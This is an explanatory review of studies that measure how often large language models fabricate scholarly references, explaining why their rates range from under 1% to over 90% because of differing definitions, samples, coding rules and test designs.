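# Why published estimates of citation fabrication rates disagree so widely

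## What a citation fabrication rate measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in their training text. When a user asks for scholarly sources, a model can produce perfectly formatted references to books and articles that don't exist. Researchers call these hallucinated, fabricated or phantom citations. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they have tried to measure how common the problem is. Some ask models for references and check the output, while others search published papers for references that can't be traced to a real work.

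Estimates of the fabrication rate vary widely. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) collected the first six systematic studies of ChatGPT, which found that between 17% and 94% of references were fabricated. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 models the same task and found rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. Audits of published papers find much lower rates. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that in August 2025 fabricated references made up between 0.21% and 0.39% of all references in three large collections of papers, and 1.91% in a fourth, a repository of social science working papers.

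The published estimates could all be correct, because a fabrication rate is a fraction and researchers have defined its numerator and denominator differently.

### The parts of a reference

A reference is one entry in a bibliography. It gives the authors, title, venue (a journal, conference or book publisher) and year, and for an article usually the volume, issue and pages. Many writers call this a "citation", which can be confusing because a paper may cite one work in five places but list it only once. Walters and Wilder count the entries in the bibliography, as do most later researchers.

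Many references also include an identifier. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a string of characters that a publisher or preprint repository assigns to a single work, and a public lookup service turns it into a link to that work. A PubMed identifier, or PMID, is the number of a record in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature. A reader can use either one to check the rest of the reference against an official record. Models get identifiers wrong too. Topaz and colleagues describe one response that gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and the heart with the PMID of an orthodontics paper.

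A model can get some parts of a reference right and others wrong. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models produce 108,000 references in computer science and checked every field against a bibliographic database. When asked for 15 references at a time, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got the DOI right in 53.5% of references, the title in 40.2% and the authors in 13.1%. It got everything right in 8.0%. Coauthors seem to be the hardest part to get right. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, models got the author list wrong in 48.3% of the references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, typically because they kept the correct first author and made up the others.

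### Why a model can invent a plausible entry

A model without a search tool generates a reference piece by piece, and each piece only has to be likely given the pieces before it. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned an article on "RFM and CLV" from 2010, with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Niimi traced some of the author names, the start of the title and the journal to different real publications, but found no match for the rest of the title or the numbers.

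Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examined a similar entry about short mental-health treatments. The listed first author had worked on the subject, and the listed coauthors had published with that person. The volume number fitted the year, and the DOI began with the same characters as the journal's genuine DOIs, although it led to no publication. An expert might well accept such an entry at a glance, perhaps more readily than an outsider would.

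How often a work appears in the training data matters a good deal to how accurately a model cites it. Of 100 references that Niimi collected, 15 were fully correct, 68 described a real paper with some detail wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the real papers, the model reproduced the bibliographic record more accurately for works with more citations, and almost word for word above roughly 1,200 citations. That threshold is rough because it comes from one model and 100 references, but the trend is what one would expect if more heavily cited works appear more often in training data.

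There is also a theoretical account, but it fits references imperfectly. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. They proved that a model whose probabilities match real frequencies will state falsehoods of this kind at a rate at least close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with birthdays in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model would be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But most publications appear many times, in other papers' bibliographies, on CVs and in indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that it is not statistically necessary for a model to invent titles, and suggest limited capacity as another possible cause.

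The later paper adds a reason why models answer even when they are unsure. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune a model to score well on such tests also tune it to guess. This fits Topaz and colleagues' finding that 24 of their 26 models declined to supply a reference in fewer than 3% of responses.

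### Three kinds of failure

Suppose two ecologists, Marta Lindqvist and Owen Hale, have written one paper together, "Seagrass recovery after harbour dredging" (2019). The people and the paper are invented. A model or a careless writer could make three kinds of error when citing it.

- A fabricated reference: "Lindqvist, M., & Hale, O. (2021). Carbon storage in dredged seagrass beds." The authors exist and the subject is theirs, but there is no such paper.
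- A partial error: "Lindqvist, M., & Harlow, P. (2018). Seagrass recovery after harbour dredging." The paper exists, and a reader could find it by its title, but the coauthor and the year are wrong.
- An unsupported citation: the correct 2019 reference, attached to the sentence "Dredging increases fish catches", when the paper contains nothing about fish.

There is no sharp line between fabrication and partial error, because a model may garble a title until it is unclear which work, if any, it refers to. Every study therefore needs a coding rule, which is a written rule for sorting references into real, partly wrong and fabricated. Walters and Wilder count a work as real if they can find a match or near-match on both title and authors. Topaz and colleagues compare only titles, using a similarity threshold and manually checking every candidate.

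Nearly all published fabrication rates exclude unsupported citations, so a bibliography with a rate of zero can still mislead readers. Detecting an unsupported citation requires reading the cited work and judging whether it supports the sentence, which a database lookup cannot do. Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported citations both more common and harder to detect than fabricated ones.

### The rate as a fraction

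In its general form the rate is

*fabrication rate = items that the coding rule counts as failures ÷ items examined*

and both halves leave room for choice. Three sets of data show how much room. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three chatbots for 300 references on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. Topaz and colleagues recorded how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 responded when they asked it to fill in missing references in biomedical passages. Topaz also led an audit of biomedical papers for *The Lancet*, whose totals Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, set out.

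| Data | Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seifi and Seyfi | 165 references with any inaccuracy | 300 references | 55.0% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | 85 references to no existing work | 300 references | 28.3% |
| Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | responses with a fabricated reference | all responses | 10.2% |
| Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | responses with a fabricated reference | answered responses | 21.3% |
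| *Lancet* audit, in Badalova and Mayr | 4,046 fabricated references | 97.1 million references | 0.004% |
| *Lancet* audit, in Badalova and Mayr | 2,810 papers with at least one | 2.5 million papers | 0.11% |

In the neurocritical care study, the numerator depends on which errors are counted. The study uses "hallucination" for any inaccuracy, even a typo in a volume number, and "fabrication" only for works that do not exist. A headline could quote either figure. The numerator also depends on the standard of proof. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, started with 464 candidate references and kept 30 after a deliberately conservative manual check. A less cautious team could have reported several times as many from the same papers.

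A fabrication rate depends on whether the denominator includes responses in which the model declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, so it fabricated in 10.2% of all responses but in about 21% of the ones it answered. Someone who already has a reference from the model needs the second figure. The choice of denominator also changes the ranking. Opus 4.8 has the lowest rate of all 26 models by the first measure, but by the second it does worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fabricated in 13.0% of responses and rarely declined.

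The *Lancet* rate per paper is 27 times the rate per reference because the average paper contributed about 39 checked references, while the average affected paper contained 1.4 fabricated ones, and 39 divided by 1.4 is roughly 27. A rate per paper is comparable to a rate per reference only after this conversion.

The gap between two models can also depend on whether fabrications are counted per response or per reference, because some models give more references than others. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gave ten models identical prompts. GPT-5-mini returned 3,555 references, of which 11.4% were fabricated, and Llama 4 Scout returned 8,952, of which 49.4% were fabricated. The Llama model's rate per reference was a little over four times as high, but it produced almost eleven times as many fabricated references for the same prompts.

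A fabrication rate also depends on the population from which its items come. The *Lancet* team could verify only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which excluded 28.5 million of the 125.6 million they had extracted. Seifi and Seyfi found that 54.1% of the fabricated references in their sample had no identifier, against 26.0% of the rest. If printed references follow the same pattern, the *Lancet* audit left out the group in which fabrications are most common. Topaz and colleagues gave models 69 passages in their experiment, 50 of which came from places where a published paper had already carried a fabricated reference, so the passages are not a random sample of what biomedical writers ask for.

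### Generation rate and prevalence

The widest gap between estimates, from tens of percent to fractions of one percent, arises because they measure two quantities. The generation rate is the share of references produced by a model under test that are fabricated. Prevalence is the share of references in a published collection that are fabricated, or the share of papers that contain a fabricated reference. The generation rate describes a model's output when someone asks for references. Without such a request the problem may not arise, and Naser found no formal references in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for any. Prevalence describes a literature, so it also reflects everything people did to that literature before it was published.

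A rough formula connects them:

*prevalence ≈ a × g × s*

Here *a* is the share of references in manuscripts that come from a model, *g* is the generation rate, and *s* is the share of fabricated references that survive until publication. Suppose *g* is 35%, about what Topaz and colleagues report for the five models in their test released in 2026. If models supplied 4% of references and a fifth of the fabricated ones survived, prevalence would be 0.28%, close to what Zhao and colleagues estimate for biomedical journals. The 4% and the fifth are illustrative guesses, but they show that a high generation rate can coexist with a very low prevalence.

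There is some evidence on both guessed factors. Authors still seem to find most of their references without a model, or at least to mix a model's suggestions with genuine entries. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase in untraceable references came mainly from papers where a small proportion of the references were untraceable, and hardly at all from papers where at least half were. They also regard the rates from prompting experiments as a likely upper bound, because in an experiment no author checks the references and removes the bad ones.

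It is less clear how many false references editors catch. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a screening tool to publishers, told Naddaf and Quill that the tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in publications. But when Zhao and colleagues compared biology preprints with their published versions, 85.3% of the untraceable references remained. These findings could both be true if editors are better at rejecting manuscripts with false references than at correcting the ones they accept, because the preprint comparison leaves out rejected manuscripts.

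Prevalence is therefore a poor guide to whether models are improving. If authors take more of their references from models, *a* rises, and prevalence can rise even while *g* falls. Some false entries in print may also not have been produced by a model. Badalova and Mayr note that the *Lancet* team also considered deliberate manipulation and paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of manufactured papers.

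### Where two figures can part

Even two generation rates, or two prevalences, can disagree because the models, subjects or prompts differ. A model may be more accurate in a famous field than in an obscure one, and in tests by Chen and colleagues, accuracy fell as they asked for more references at once. These are differences in the models' behavior, and a good measurement should show them.

The remaining disagreement comes from the researchers and their tools. Researchers using a strict coding rule count some references as fabricated that a lenient rule would class as partial errors. A small sample can produce almost any rate, and the 94% at the top of the early ChatGPT range comes from 18 references. Two human raters may judge the same garbled title differently. A checker, software that looks up each reference in bibliographic databases, will flag a genuine book chapter that is missing from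 its databases, even though a person searching the publisher's website would find it.

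## Hand-checked studies of single chatbots

The first researchers to measure fabrication did it by hand. Most were doctors or university teachers who typed questions from their own field into one chatbot and searched for every reference it returned. Some had set out to measure something else. In February 2023, Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu planned to rate how relevant ChatGPT's references were to a set of medical questions (*Learning to fake it*, 2023). They could not find the first six articles, so they changed the study to check whether the references existed.

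### Walters and Wilder's 84 papers

Walters and Wilder ran one of the most thorough of these early studies. In the first week of April 2023, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was free in ChatGPT, and GPT-4, which required a subscription, write short literature reviews on the same 42 topics. The topics were typical of first-year composition courses at US universities, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes, the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. For each paper, they instructed the model to act as an academic researcher and write about 2,000 words citing at least five scholarly sources. None of the papers was longer than 1,400 words, and 12 of the GPT-3.5 papers cited fewer than five works. The 84 papers contained 636 references, 222 from GPT-3.5 and 414 from GPT-4.

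Walters and Wilder searched for each work in Google, Google Scholar, Amazon, the Directory of Open Access Journals, PubMed, Scopus, the library catalog WorldCat, and journal and publisher websites. If they still couldn't find a work, they browsed the cited journal issue and searched the publisher's site. They judged whether a work was real only by its title and authors, so a real article cited with the wrong journal name did not count as fabricated.

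They then checked the real references for what they call substantive errors: a wrong author, title, date, journal, publisher, volume, issue or page number, or anything else that might make the work hard to find. They recorded capitalization and other formatting mistakes separately.

GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Of the real references, 43% from GPT-3.5 and 24% from GPT-4 had at least one substantive error, so only about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of substantive errors. Errors in numbers were the most common. Among GPT-3.5's real references, 22% had the wrong year and 6% the wrong title, and 34% of the articles and chapters had a wrong volume, issue or page number. One paper that GPT-3.5 wrote included a warning that its bibliography entries were samples, not actual sources.

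Fabrication rates depended heavily on the type of source. GPT-3.5 fabricated 73% of the journal articles it cited but only 23% of the books. For GPT-4 the figures were 18% and 8%. Both models fabricated 70% of book chapters, though there were only 33 chapters in total. Walters and Wilder reported an overall rate of 55% for GPT-3.5, but would have reported 73% from the same papers if they had counted only journal articles.

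Because the topics, prompts and coding rule stayed the same, the drop from 55% to 18% is good evidence that GPT-4 fabricated less on this task. The improvement may not carry over to other fields. *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, a notice by Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval, reports only a slight improvement in economics. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* recounts that Linardon and colleagues still found 35 fabricated references among 176 from the later GPT-4o.

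### The six studies before it

Walters and Wilder collected six earlier studies: the one by Gravel and colleagues and five others. *A preliminary investigation of fake peer-reviewed citations and references generated by ChatGPT* (Day, 2023) asked about geography. *Accuracy of Information and References Using ChatGPT-3* (Wagner and Ertl-Wagner, 2024, first published online in 2023) asked 88 questions about radiology. *Quality of citation data using the natural language processing tool ChatGPT* (Hueber and Kleyer, 2023) tested rheumatology. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT write short medical papers, and *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality* (Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues, 2023) had it write research protocols. The counts and rates below come from Walters and Wilder.

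| Study | ChatGPT version | Field | Texts | References | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.5 | Geography | 5 | 18 | 94% |
| Gravel and colleagues | 3.5 | Medicine | 20 | 59 | 69% |
| Wagner and Ertl-Wagner | 3 | Radiology | 88 | 343 | 64% |
| Hueber and Kleyer | 4 (uncertain) | Rheumatology | 3 | 19 | 58% |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | 3.5 | Medicine | 30 | 115 | 47% |
| Athaluri and colleagues | 3 | Medicine | 50 | 178 | 17% |

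The rows marked "3" and "3.5" in the version column probably describe much the same system in different months, because ChatGPT launched with a model from the GPT-3.5 series. Differences in the model therefore probably explain little of the spread in fabrication rates, which runs from 17% to 94% (51% when pooled).

The tasks did differ. Gravel and colleagues based their 20 questions on the objectives of papers that four leading medical journals had published in late 2022, more than a year after ChatGPT's training data ended. They asked the model "Do you have references for this?" only after it had answered, so it had to supply sources for text it had already written. They checked the first three references for each answer, 59 in total, and found that 41 did not exist. The other 18 were 11 articles, five websites and two books. Only three of the articles had no citation errors.

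Unlike most researchers, Wagner and Ertl-Wagner also checked whether the real references were useful. They found 124 of the 343 references through an internet search. They judged that 47 of those contained enough background to answer the question, so about 14% of all the references were both real and useful.

### Real works with wrong details

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran their test on April 12, 2023, within days of Walters and Wilder's, and also used GPT-3.5. They combined three themes (prevention, recent advances and healthcare disparities) with ten medical fields to make 30 prompts. Each prompt asked for a short paper for a general audience that cited at least three papers in Medline, the main database behind PubMed, and gave a PubMed number for each. Two researchers independently looked up the 115 references and settled disagreements by discussion. They classed 54 references (47%)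 as fabricated, 53 (46%) as real but inaccurate and 8 (7%) as real and accurate.

The fabrication rate is close to Walters and Wilder's 55%, but far more of the real references contained errors, 53 of 61 (87%) compared with 43% in Walters and Wilder. A good part of this difference is probably because Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked for PubMed numbers, while Walters and Wilder did not ask for identifiers. ChatGPT gave a wrong number in 93% of references, which works out to 107 of 115, all but the eight accurate ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that accuracy might have been better without this requirement, but it was not the only problem. In one of the study's examples, the authors, title and journal are right, but the year, volume, pages and PubMed number are all wrong.

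ChatGPT's fabrication rate also varied with the paper's theme. It fabricated 66% of references in papers on healthcare disparities, 36% in those on prevention and 34% in those on recent advances. Rates by medical field ranged from 10% in immunology to 75% in pulmonology, but each field had only three papers and between 9 and 14 references, so one response with many fabricated references could greatly change a field's rate.

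*Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* (Suppadungsuk, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test in nephrology, the study of kidney disease. Instead of requesting an essay, the researchers asked a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 directly for references to recent literature on 12 kidney topics, and collected about 50 on each. They checked each reference's authors, title, journal, year, DOI and web link. The 610 references fell into four categories.

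| Verdict | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 192 | 31% |
| Incomplete (at least one of the six elements missing) | 40 | 7% |
| Real, with at least one element wrong | 256 | 42% |
| Real, with all six elements right | 122 | 20% |

Under their written rule, a reference counts as fabricated only if every element is false. Applied literally, this would leave out an invented article attributed to a real journal, and the 31% figure would be too low. In practice they seem to have used a broader definition. Only 0.3% of the references they classed as real had a wrong title, so they must almost always have classed references with invented titles as fabricated.

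Most of the errors in the real references were in the DOI or the link. Suppadungsuk and colleagues found a wrong link in 68% of these references and a wrong DOI in 54%, but wrong authors in only 3%. Every reference with a correct link was also correct in all other details. The PubMed numbers in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study followed the same pattern, which suggests that the share of "fully correct" references depends heavily on which identifiers the researchers ask for.

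Fabrication rates varied even more by topic than in the general medical study. ChatGPT fabricated 4% of references on acute kidney injury and 68% on electrolyte disorders. The paper's text also gives a range of 1% to 18%, but those figures appear to be each topic's share of all 192 fabricated references, not its fabrication rate.

### When the DOI decides

Two studies compared academic fields and appear to disagree about whether the field matters. Mugaanyi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in July and August 2023 for *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References* (2024). They had it write introductions on five biomedical topics, which they call natural sciences, and five humanities topics, which covered philosophy and psychology. The model produced 102 references. Two researchers searched for each work and looked up its DOI separately.

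Mugaanyi and colleagues located 72.7% of the science works and 76.6% of the humanities works that GPT-3.5 cited, so the fabrication rates were about 27% and 23%, which did not differ significantly. DOI errors were more common, especially in the humanities. The DOI did not exist or belonged to a different work in 61.8% of science references and 89.4% of humanities references. Mugaanyi and colleagues note that humanities publishers have been slower to adopt DOIs and that humanities scholars often cite books, which may not have one. When a work has no DOI, a model asked to give one for every reference will tend to make one up.

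The paper also compares the wrong DOIs with the right ones by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. According to the abstract, the humanities DOIs were further from the correct ones, but the results give a higher average distance for the sciences (64) than for the humanities (42). An average of 64 is also implausible because most DOIs are much shorter than 64 characters. The team's software can also return a similarity score from 0 to 100, where higher means closer. If the figures are similarity scores, they fit the other results.

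Jordan MacDonald, a doctoral student in psychology, found a much wider spread in fabrication rates among more closely related fields. Dolan (2024) reports in *ChatGPT hallucinates fake but plausible scientific citations at a staggering rate* that MacDonald asked GPT-3.5 for 50 references in each of six branches of psychology. The overall fabrication rate was 32.3%, but it ranged from 6% in neuropsychology to 60% in the psychology of religion.

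MacDonald counted a reference as fabricated if its DOI did not lead to a real document. Under this rule, a real article with a mistyped DOI is wrongly counted as fabricated, and an invented article is wrongly counted as real if its DOI happens to open an unrelated paper. MacDonald noticed the second problem after inspecting a sample more closely, and told Dolan that nearly every reference was either entirely fake or had some invented element.

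In Mugaanyi and colleagues' study, the DOI led to some real document for 39 of the 55 science references and 18 of the 47 humanities references. MacDonald's rule would therefore have raised the fabrication rate from 27% to 29% for the sciences and from 23% to 62% for the humanities. Some of MacDonald's gap between neuropsychology and the psychology of religion may also reflect how often each field uses DOIs, but it is hard to say how much without searching for the 300 works by title.

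### From 17% to 94%

The lowest and highest rates among the early studies both come from ChatGPT in its first few months. Athaluri and colleagues asked it for 50 novel research topics that medical undergraduates in India could take on, then had it write a research protocol for each, with a DOI for every reference. Five researchers each searched Scopus, Google and PubMed for all 178 references. They found 109 with a valid DOI, 41 real works with a wrong DOI and 28 works they could not trace.

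Researchers report different rates even for this one result. Bhattacharyya and colleagues quote 16%, which is 28 divided by 178. Walters and Wilder give 17% for journal articles, which matches 28 out of 168, the total without seven websites and three books. They add that the rate may be as high as 23% when book chapters and websites are included.

Day, a geographer at Okanagan College in British Columbia, did not recognize the references ChatGPT gave in answer to geography questions. In an interview for Fox News' *Catching ChatGPT cheaters*, Day described looking through volumes and page numbers on the journals' home pages and searching Google Scholar for some of the titles. "I never found one that was accurate, complete and existent," Day said. Walters and Wilder's figure of 94% represents 17 of 18 references.

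Part of the gap could come from how the studies defined fabrication. Athaluri and colleagues searched separately for the title, the DOI and the full reference, and accepted any trace of the article as proof that it existed. Day's standard, "accurate, complete and existent", is much stricter, and someone who looks only at the stated volume and pages will miss a real article with the wrong numbers. But if Athaluri and colleagues had counted every reference with a wrong DOI as fabricated, their rate would have risen only to 39%. They did not report errors in authors or years, so their rate by Day's full standard is unknown.

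The choice of topics may matter more. Athaluri and colleagues had ChatGPT choose them, and it picked broad subjects such as the effect of exercise on cognitive function. A model presumably suggests topics that are common in its training data, and it is also likely to have learned real references on those topics. This could also explain the low rate in *ChatGPT and artificial hallucinations in stem cell research*, where ChatGPT again supplied the keywords and 13 of the 86 journal references in its essays (15%) were fabricated. Two studies are limited evidence, though, and neither compared ChatGPT's topics with ones chosen by people.

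Medicine as a field cannot explain the low rate, since the rates in the other medical studies in the table range from 47% to 69%. In *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, 66% of 115 references on preventing migraine were not real. Some of those prompts asked about drugs that have no role in treating migraine, so there may have been little for ChatGPT to cite. Rates can also differ sharply within a single specialty. In *Accelerating medical education with ChatGPT*, all ten papers that ChatGPT gave on lung imaging in COVID-19 were real, but of the ten it gave on diversity in radiology, nine were fictitious and the other was off topic.

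Source type does not explain Athaluri and colleagues' low rate either, because nearly all their references were to articles, the type that GPT-3.5 fabricated most often in Walters and Wilder's test. It may help explain Day's high rate. Day's title refers to peer-reviewed work, so the fairest comparison may be the 73% that Walters and Wilder found for articles. If the true rate were 73% and references were independent, a sample of 18 would include 17 or more fabrications about 3% of the time. Fabrications tend to cluster in the same answers, so the real chance is probably higher.

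Beyond this, the difference between the two studies' results cannot be attributed to any particular cause, because the field, topics, prompts, coding rule and people doing the searching all differed. To separate these effects, someone would have had to put Day's questions and Athaluri and colleagues' topics to the same version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and code all the answers by one rule.

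### The reach of a manual search

Because they searched by hand, Walters and Wilder could confirm that a cited article was missing from its supposed journal issue, and Mugaanyi and colleagues could find real works that had been cited with false DOIs. Hand-checking also shows what kinds of mistakes a model makes. The early studies found fairly consistently that numbers and identifiers are wrong more often than titles, even though their fabrication rates differ widely.

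Checking citations by hand is slow, so the samples are narrow. Mugaanyi and colleagues used ten topics, and Day used five texts. Most teams tested one version of one chatbot over a few days or weeks. Walters and Wilder ran each prompt once per model, so they could not measure how much the answers vary when a prompt is repeated.

Collecting more references does not solve this by itself. For *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026), five medical students each asked ChatGPT-5 the same 70 questions about orthopedic surgery in early 2026. They collected 2,736 references, more than four times as many as Walters and Wilder, and found that 7.1% were fabricated and 49.3% were correct in every detail. Only 28 of the 350 responses contained no errors. The students noticed titles that blended two similar studies and PubMed numbers off by a single digit.

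All 70 questions came from four clinical guidelines, so the sample covers few subjects despite its size. Bernstein and colleagues also classed a work as hallucinated if PubMed did not index it, which could include some real publications, and only one student checked each response. ChatGPT could search the web during the test, but the team did not record when it did. The drop from GPT-3.5's 55% to 7.1% could therefore be due to a better model, web search, the subject or the PubMed rule. Testing these possibilities across many models would require looking up tens of thousands of references, more than a small team can check by hand.

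## Automated tests of many models

Researchers need software to look up tens of thousands of references. They can send prompts to a model through its API (the interface that other programs use), extract the references from the replies with a script, and search bibliographic databases for each one. Running the 13 models in the largest of three such tests from 2026 cost only about $800. But researchers have to turn most of their judgments into fixed rules before they have seen the references.

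### Three test designs

Naser tested ten models on 101 topics in four fields: structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and natural language processing and AI. The topics ranged from seismic retrofit of masonry buildings to mRNA vaccine design. Naser chose small and mid-sized models and left out the largest ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus.

Some prompts asked for at least eight papers from memory and told the model to cite only papers it was confident existed. Others supplied a list of candidate papers and asked the model to pick the five best. The control prompts asked for an explanation of the topic and told the model not to cite anything, so the lack of references in the replies doesn't show what models do when a prompt doesn't mention citations.

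Naser's software extracted 69,557 references and searched for them in Crossref, a registry of DOIs, and in OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two large indexes of research papers. It scored each match from 0 to 100, mostly on the title but also on the authors and year. Naser counted the 41.7% of references that scored below 80 as hallucinated.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on computer science alone, across the 40 subject areas used by the preprint server arXiv. Each prompt named an area and an example paper, and told the model to list exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references and not to return an empty list. The researchers turned on online search and step-by-step reasoning for half of the runs, and their main results combine both halves.

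The models had to reply in a strict data format. About 9% of replies broke it, and Xu and colleagues left those out of the fabrication rates. One small ByteDance model followed the format in only 49% of its replies, so its fabrication rate of 78.6% covers only those replies. The software searched for the remaining 331,809 references in DBLP, an index of computer science publications, then in Google Scholar, then on the open web. It compared only titles and found no close match for 50.3% of the references.

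Topaz and colleagues asked for one reference at a time. They removed a reference from each of 69 published biomedical passages and had 26 models supply the missing reference, including a title, authors, journal, year and either a PubMed number or a DOI. They used two versions of the prompt, repeated the runs, and collected between 382 and 1,378 responses from each model. They counted a response as fabricated if they could not match its title to any paper in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. By this measure, 55.4% of the 24,518 responses were fabricated.

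| | Naser | Xu and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 13 | 26 |
| Subject | Four fields | Computer science | Biomedicine |
| Request | At least eight papers, or five from a list | Exactly 10, 20 or 30 papers | One paper for a given passage |
| Web search | Off | On in half of the runs | Off |
| Compared with databases | Title, authors, year | Title | Title |
| Items | 69,557 references | 331,809 references | 24,518 responses |
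| Lowest rate | GPT-5-mini, 11.4% | DeepSeek-V3.1, 14.2% | Claude Opus 4.8, 10.2% |
| Highest rate | Claude Haiku 4.5, 56.8% | Hunyuan-A13B, 94.9% | Ministral 3B, 98.4% |

The highest rate in each test depends a lot on which weak models the researchers included. Ministral 3B has only 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than leading models have. Topaz and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, which fabricated 91.7% of its citations.

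Naser's highest rate is lower partly because models could copy some references from candidate lists instead of recalling them. When models had to recall papers, they fabricated 55.0% of references if the prompt asked for seminal work and 74.1% if it asked for recent work. The overall rate of 41.7% is lower than both, so it must also include papers that models picked from the lists.

### Passages that had carried a fabricated reference

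Topaz and colleagues took 50 of their 69 passages from places where a fabricated reference had appeared in print, to see whether the same text would lead a model to fabricate again. The other 19, which had carried real references, served as controls.

The 50 passages may well be harder than average. An author who knew of a suitable paper would probably have cited it, so fabricated references may be most common where a claim is obscure or has no support in the literature. If a chatbot wrote both the passage and the reference, there may never have been a source for the claim. A model should then decline to give one, but most of the models almost never did.

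The coding rule makes the task easier, though, because a response passed if it named any real paper with a working identifier, even one that didn't support the passage. A model could therefore pass by citing a famous paper on the general subject. A fabricated reference in print may also come from a careless author using an early chatbot, and the passage itself may be ordinary.

The models don't seem to have copied the printed fabrications from their training data. Their titles had little in common with the originals (the average similarity was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the identifiers almost never matched.

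Topaz and colleagues do not report separate rates for the two groups of passages, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of passages raised the overall rate. If the models fabricated 65% of references for the 50 passages and 30% for the 19 controls, the combined rate would be about 55%, which is what the researchers found, but nearly double the rate for ordinary passages. The researchers adjusted the results for models that were tested on only some of the passages, but they kept the same mix of 50 and 19, so the adjustment cannot show what would happen with ordinary biomedical text. Comparisons between models are safer, since 23 of the 26 models answered all 69 passages.

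### Differences between fields

In Naser's test, models fabricated 26.6% of references in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser suggests that the models were trained on more of the literature in some fields than in others. AI researchers post much of their work online as free preprints, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

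The real references in the test are consistent with this explanation. For each model, between 77% and 92% of them were to works anyone can read for free, compared with roughly half of the published literature. The works were also well known, with median citation counts of about 360 to 1,130 depending on the model, compared with typical medians of 50 to 100 in the four fields.

Xu and colleagues found even larger differences within computer science. Averaged over the 13 models, fabrication rates ranged from 28.8% in computation and language to 80.2% in digital libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 fabricated 21.8% of its references overall but 97.2% in digital libraries. The rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, the most accurate model in the test, ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a category for miscellaneous computer science.

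The two tests give similar rates for language processing (26.6% and 28.8%), but this may be a coincidence. Naser's category also includes AI, and Xu and colleagues found a rate of 57.3% in arXiv's artificial intelligence category.

The example papers probably explain some of the differences between areas of computer science. A model asked for 30 references related to a new and narrow paper has a harder task than one asked about a classic. The new paper may also lead the model to cite more recent work. Xu and colleagues found that 98.8% of the references dated 2025 were fabricated, compared with 27.6% of those dated 2000.

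Examples in the prompt can distort the results in other ways too. Grok 4 Fast fabricated every reference it gave in artificial intelligence, mostly by combining pieces of the example papers. In networking, the real title that models gave most often was "Green Traffic Engineering for Satellite Networks Using Segment Routing Flexible Algorithm". This paper is unlikely to be a classic, so the models may have been repeating the example they were given.

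### Model version and size

Within a model family, the larger model fabricated less in every pair that Naser or Topaz and colleagues tested.

| Family | Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Naser | nano, 23.3% | mini, 11.4% |
| Llama 4 | Naser | Scout, 49.4% | Maverick, 33.5% |
| Llama 4 | Topaz and colleagues | Scout, 81.4% | Maverick, 48.1% |
| GPT-4o | Topaz and colleagues | mini, 83.4% | GPT-4o, 35.9% |
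| Gemini 2.5 | Topaz and colleagues | Flash, 76.7% | Pro, 50.6% |
| Qwen3 | Topaz and colleagues | 8B, 91.7% | 235B, 76.1% |
| gpt-oss | Topaz and colleagues | 20b, 89.2% | 120b, 78.6% |

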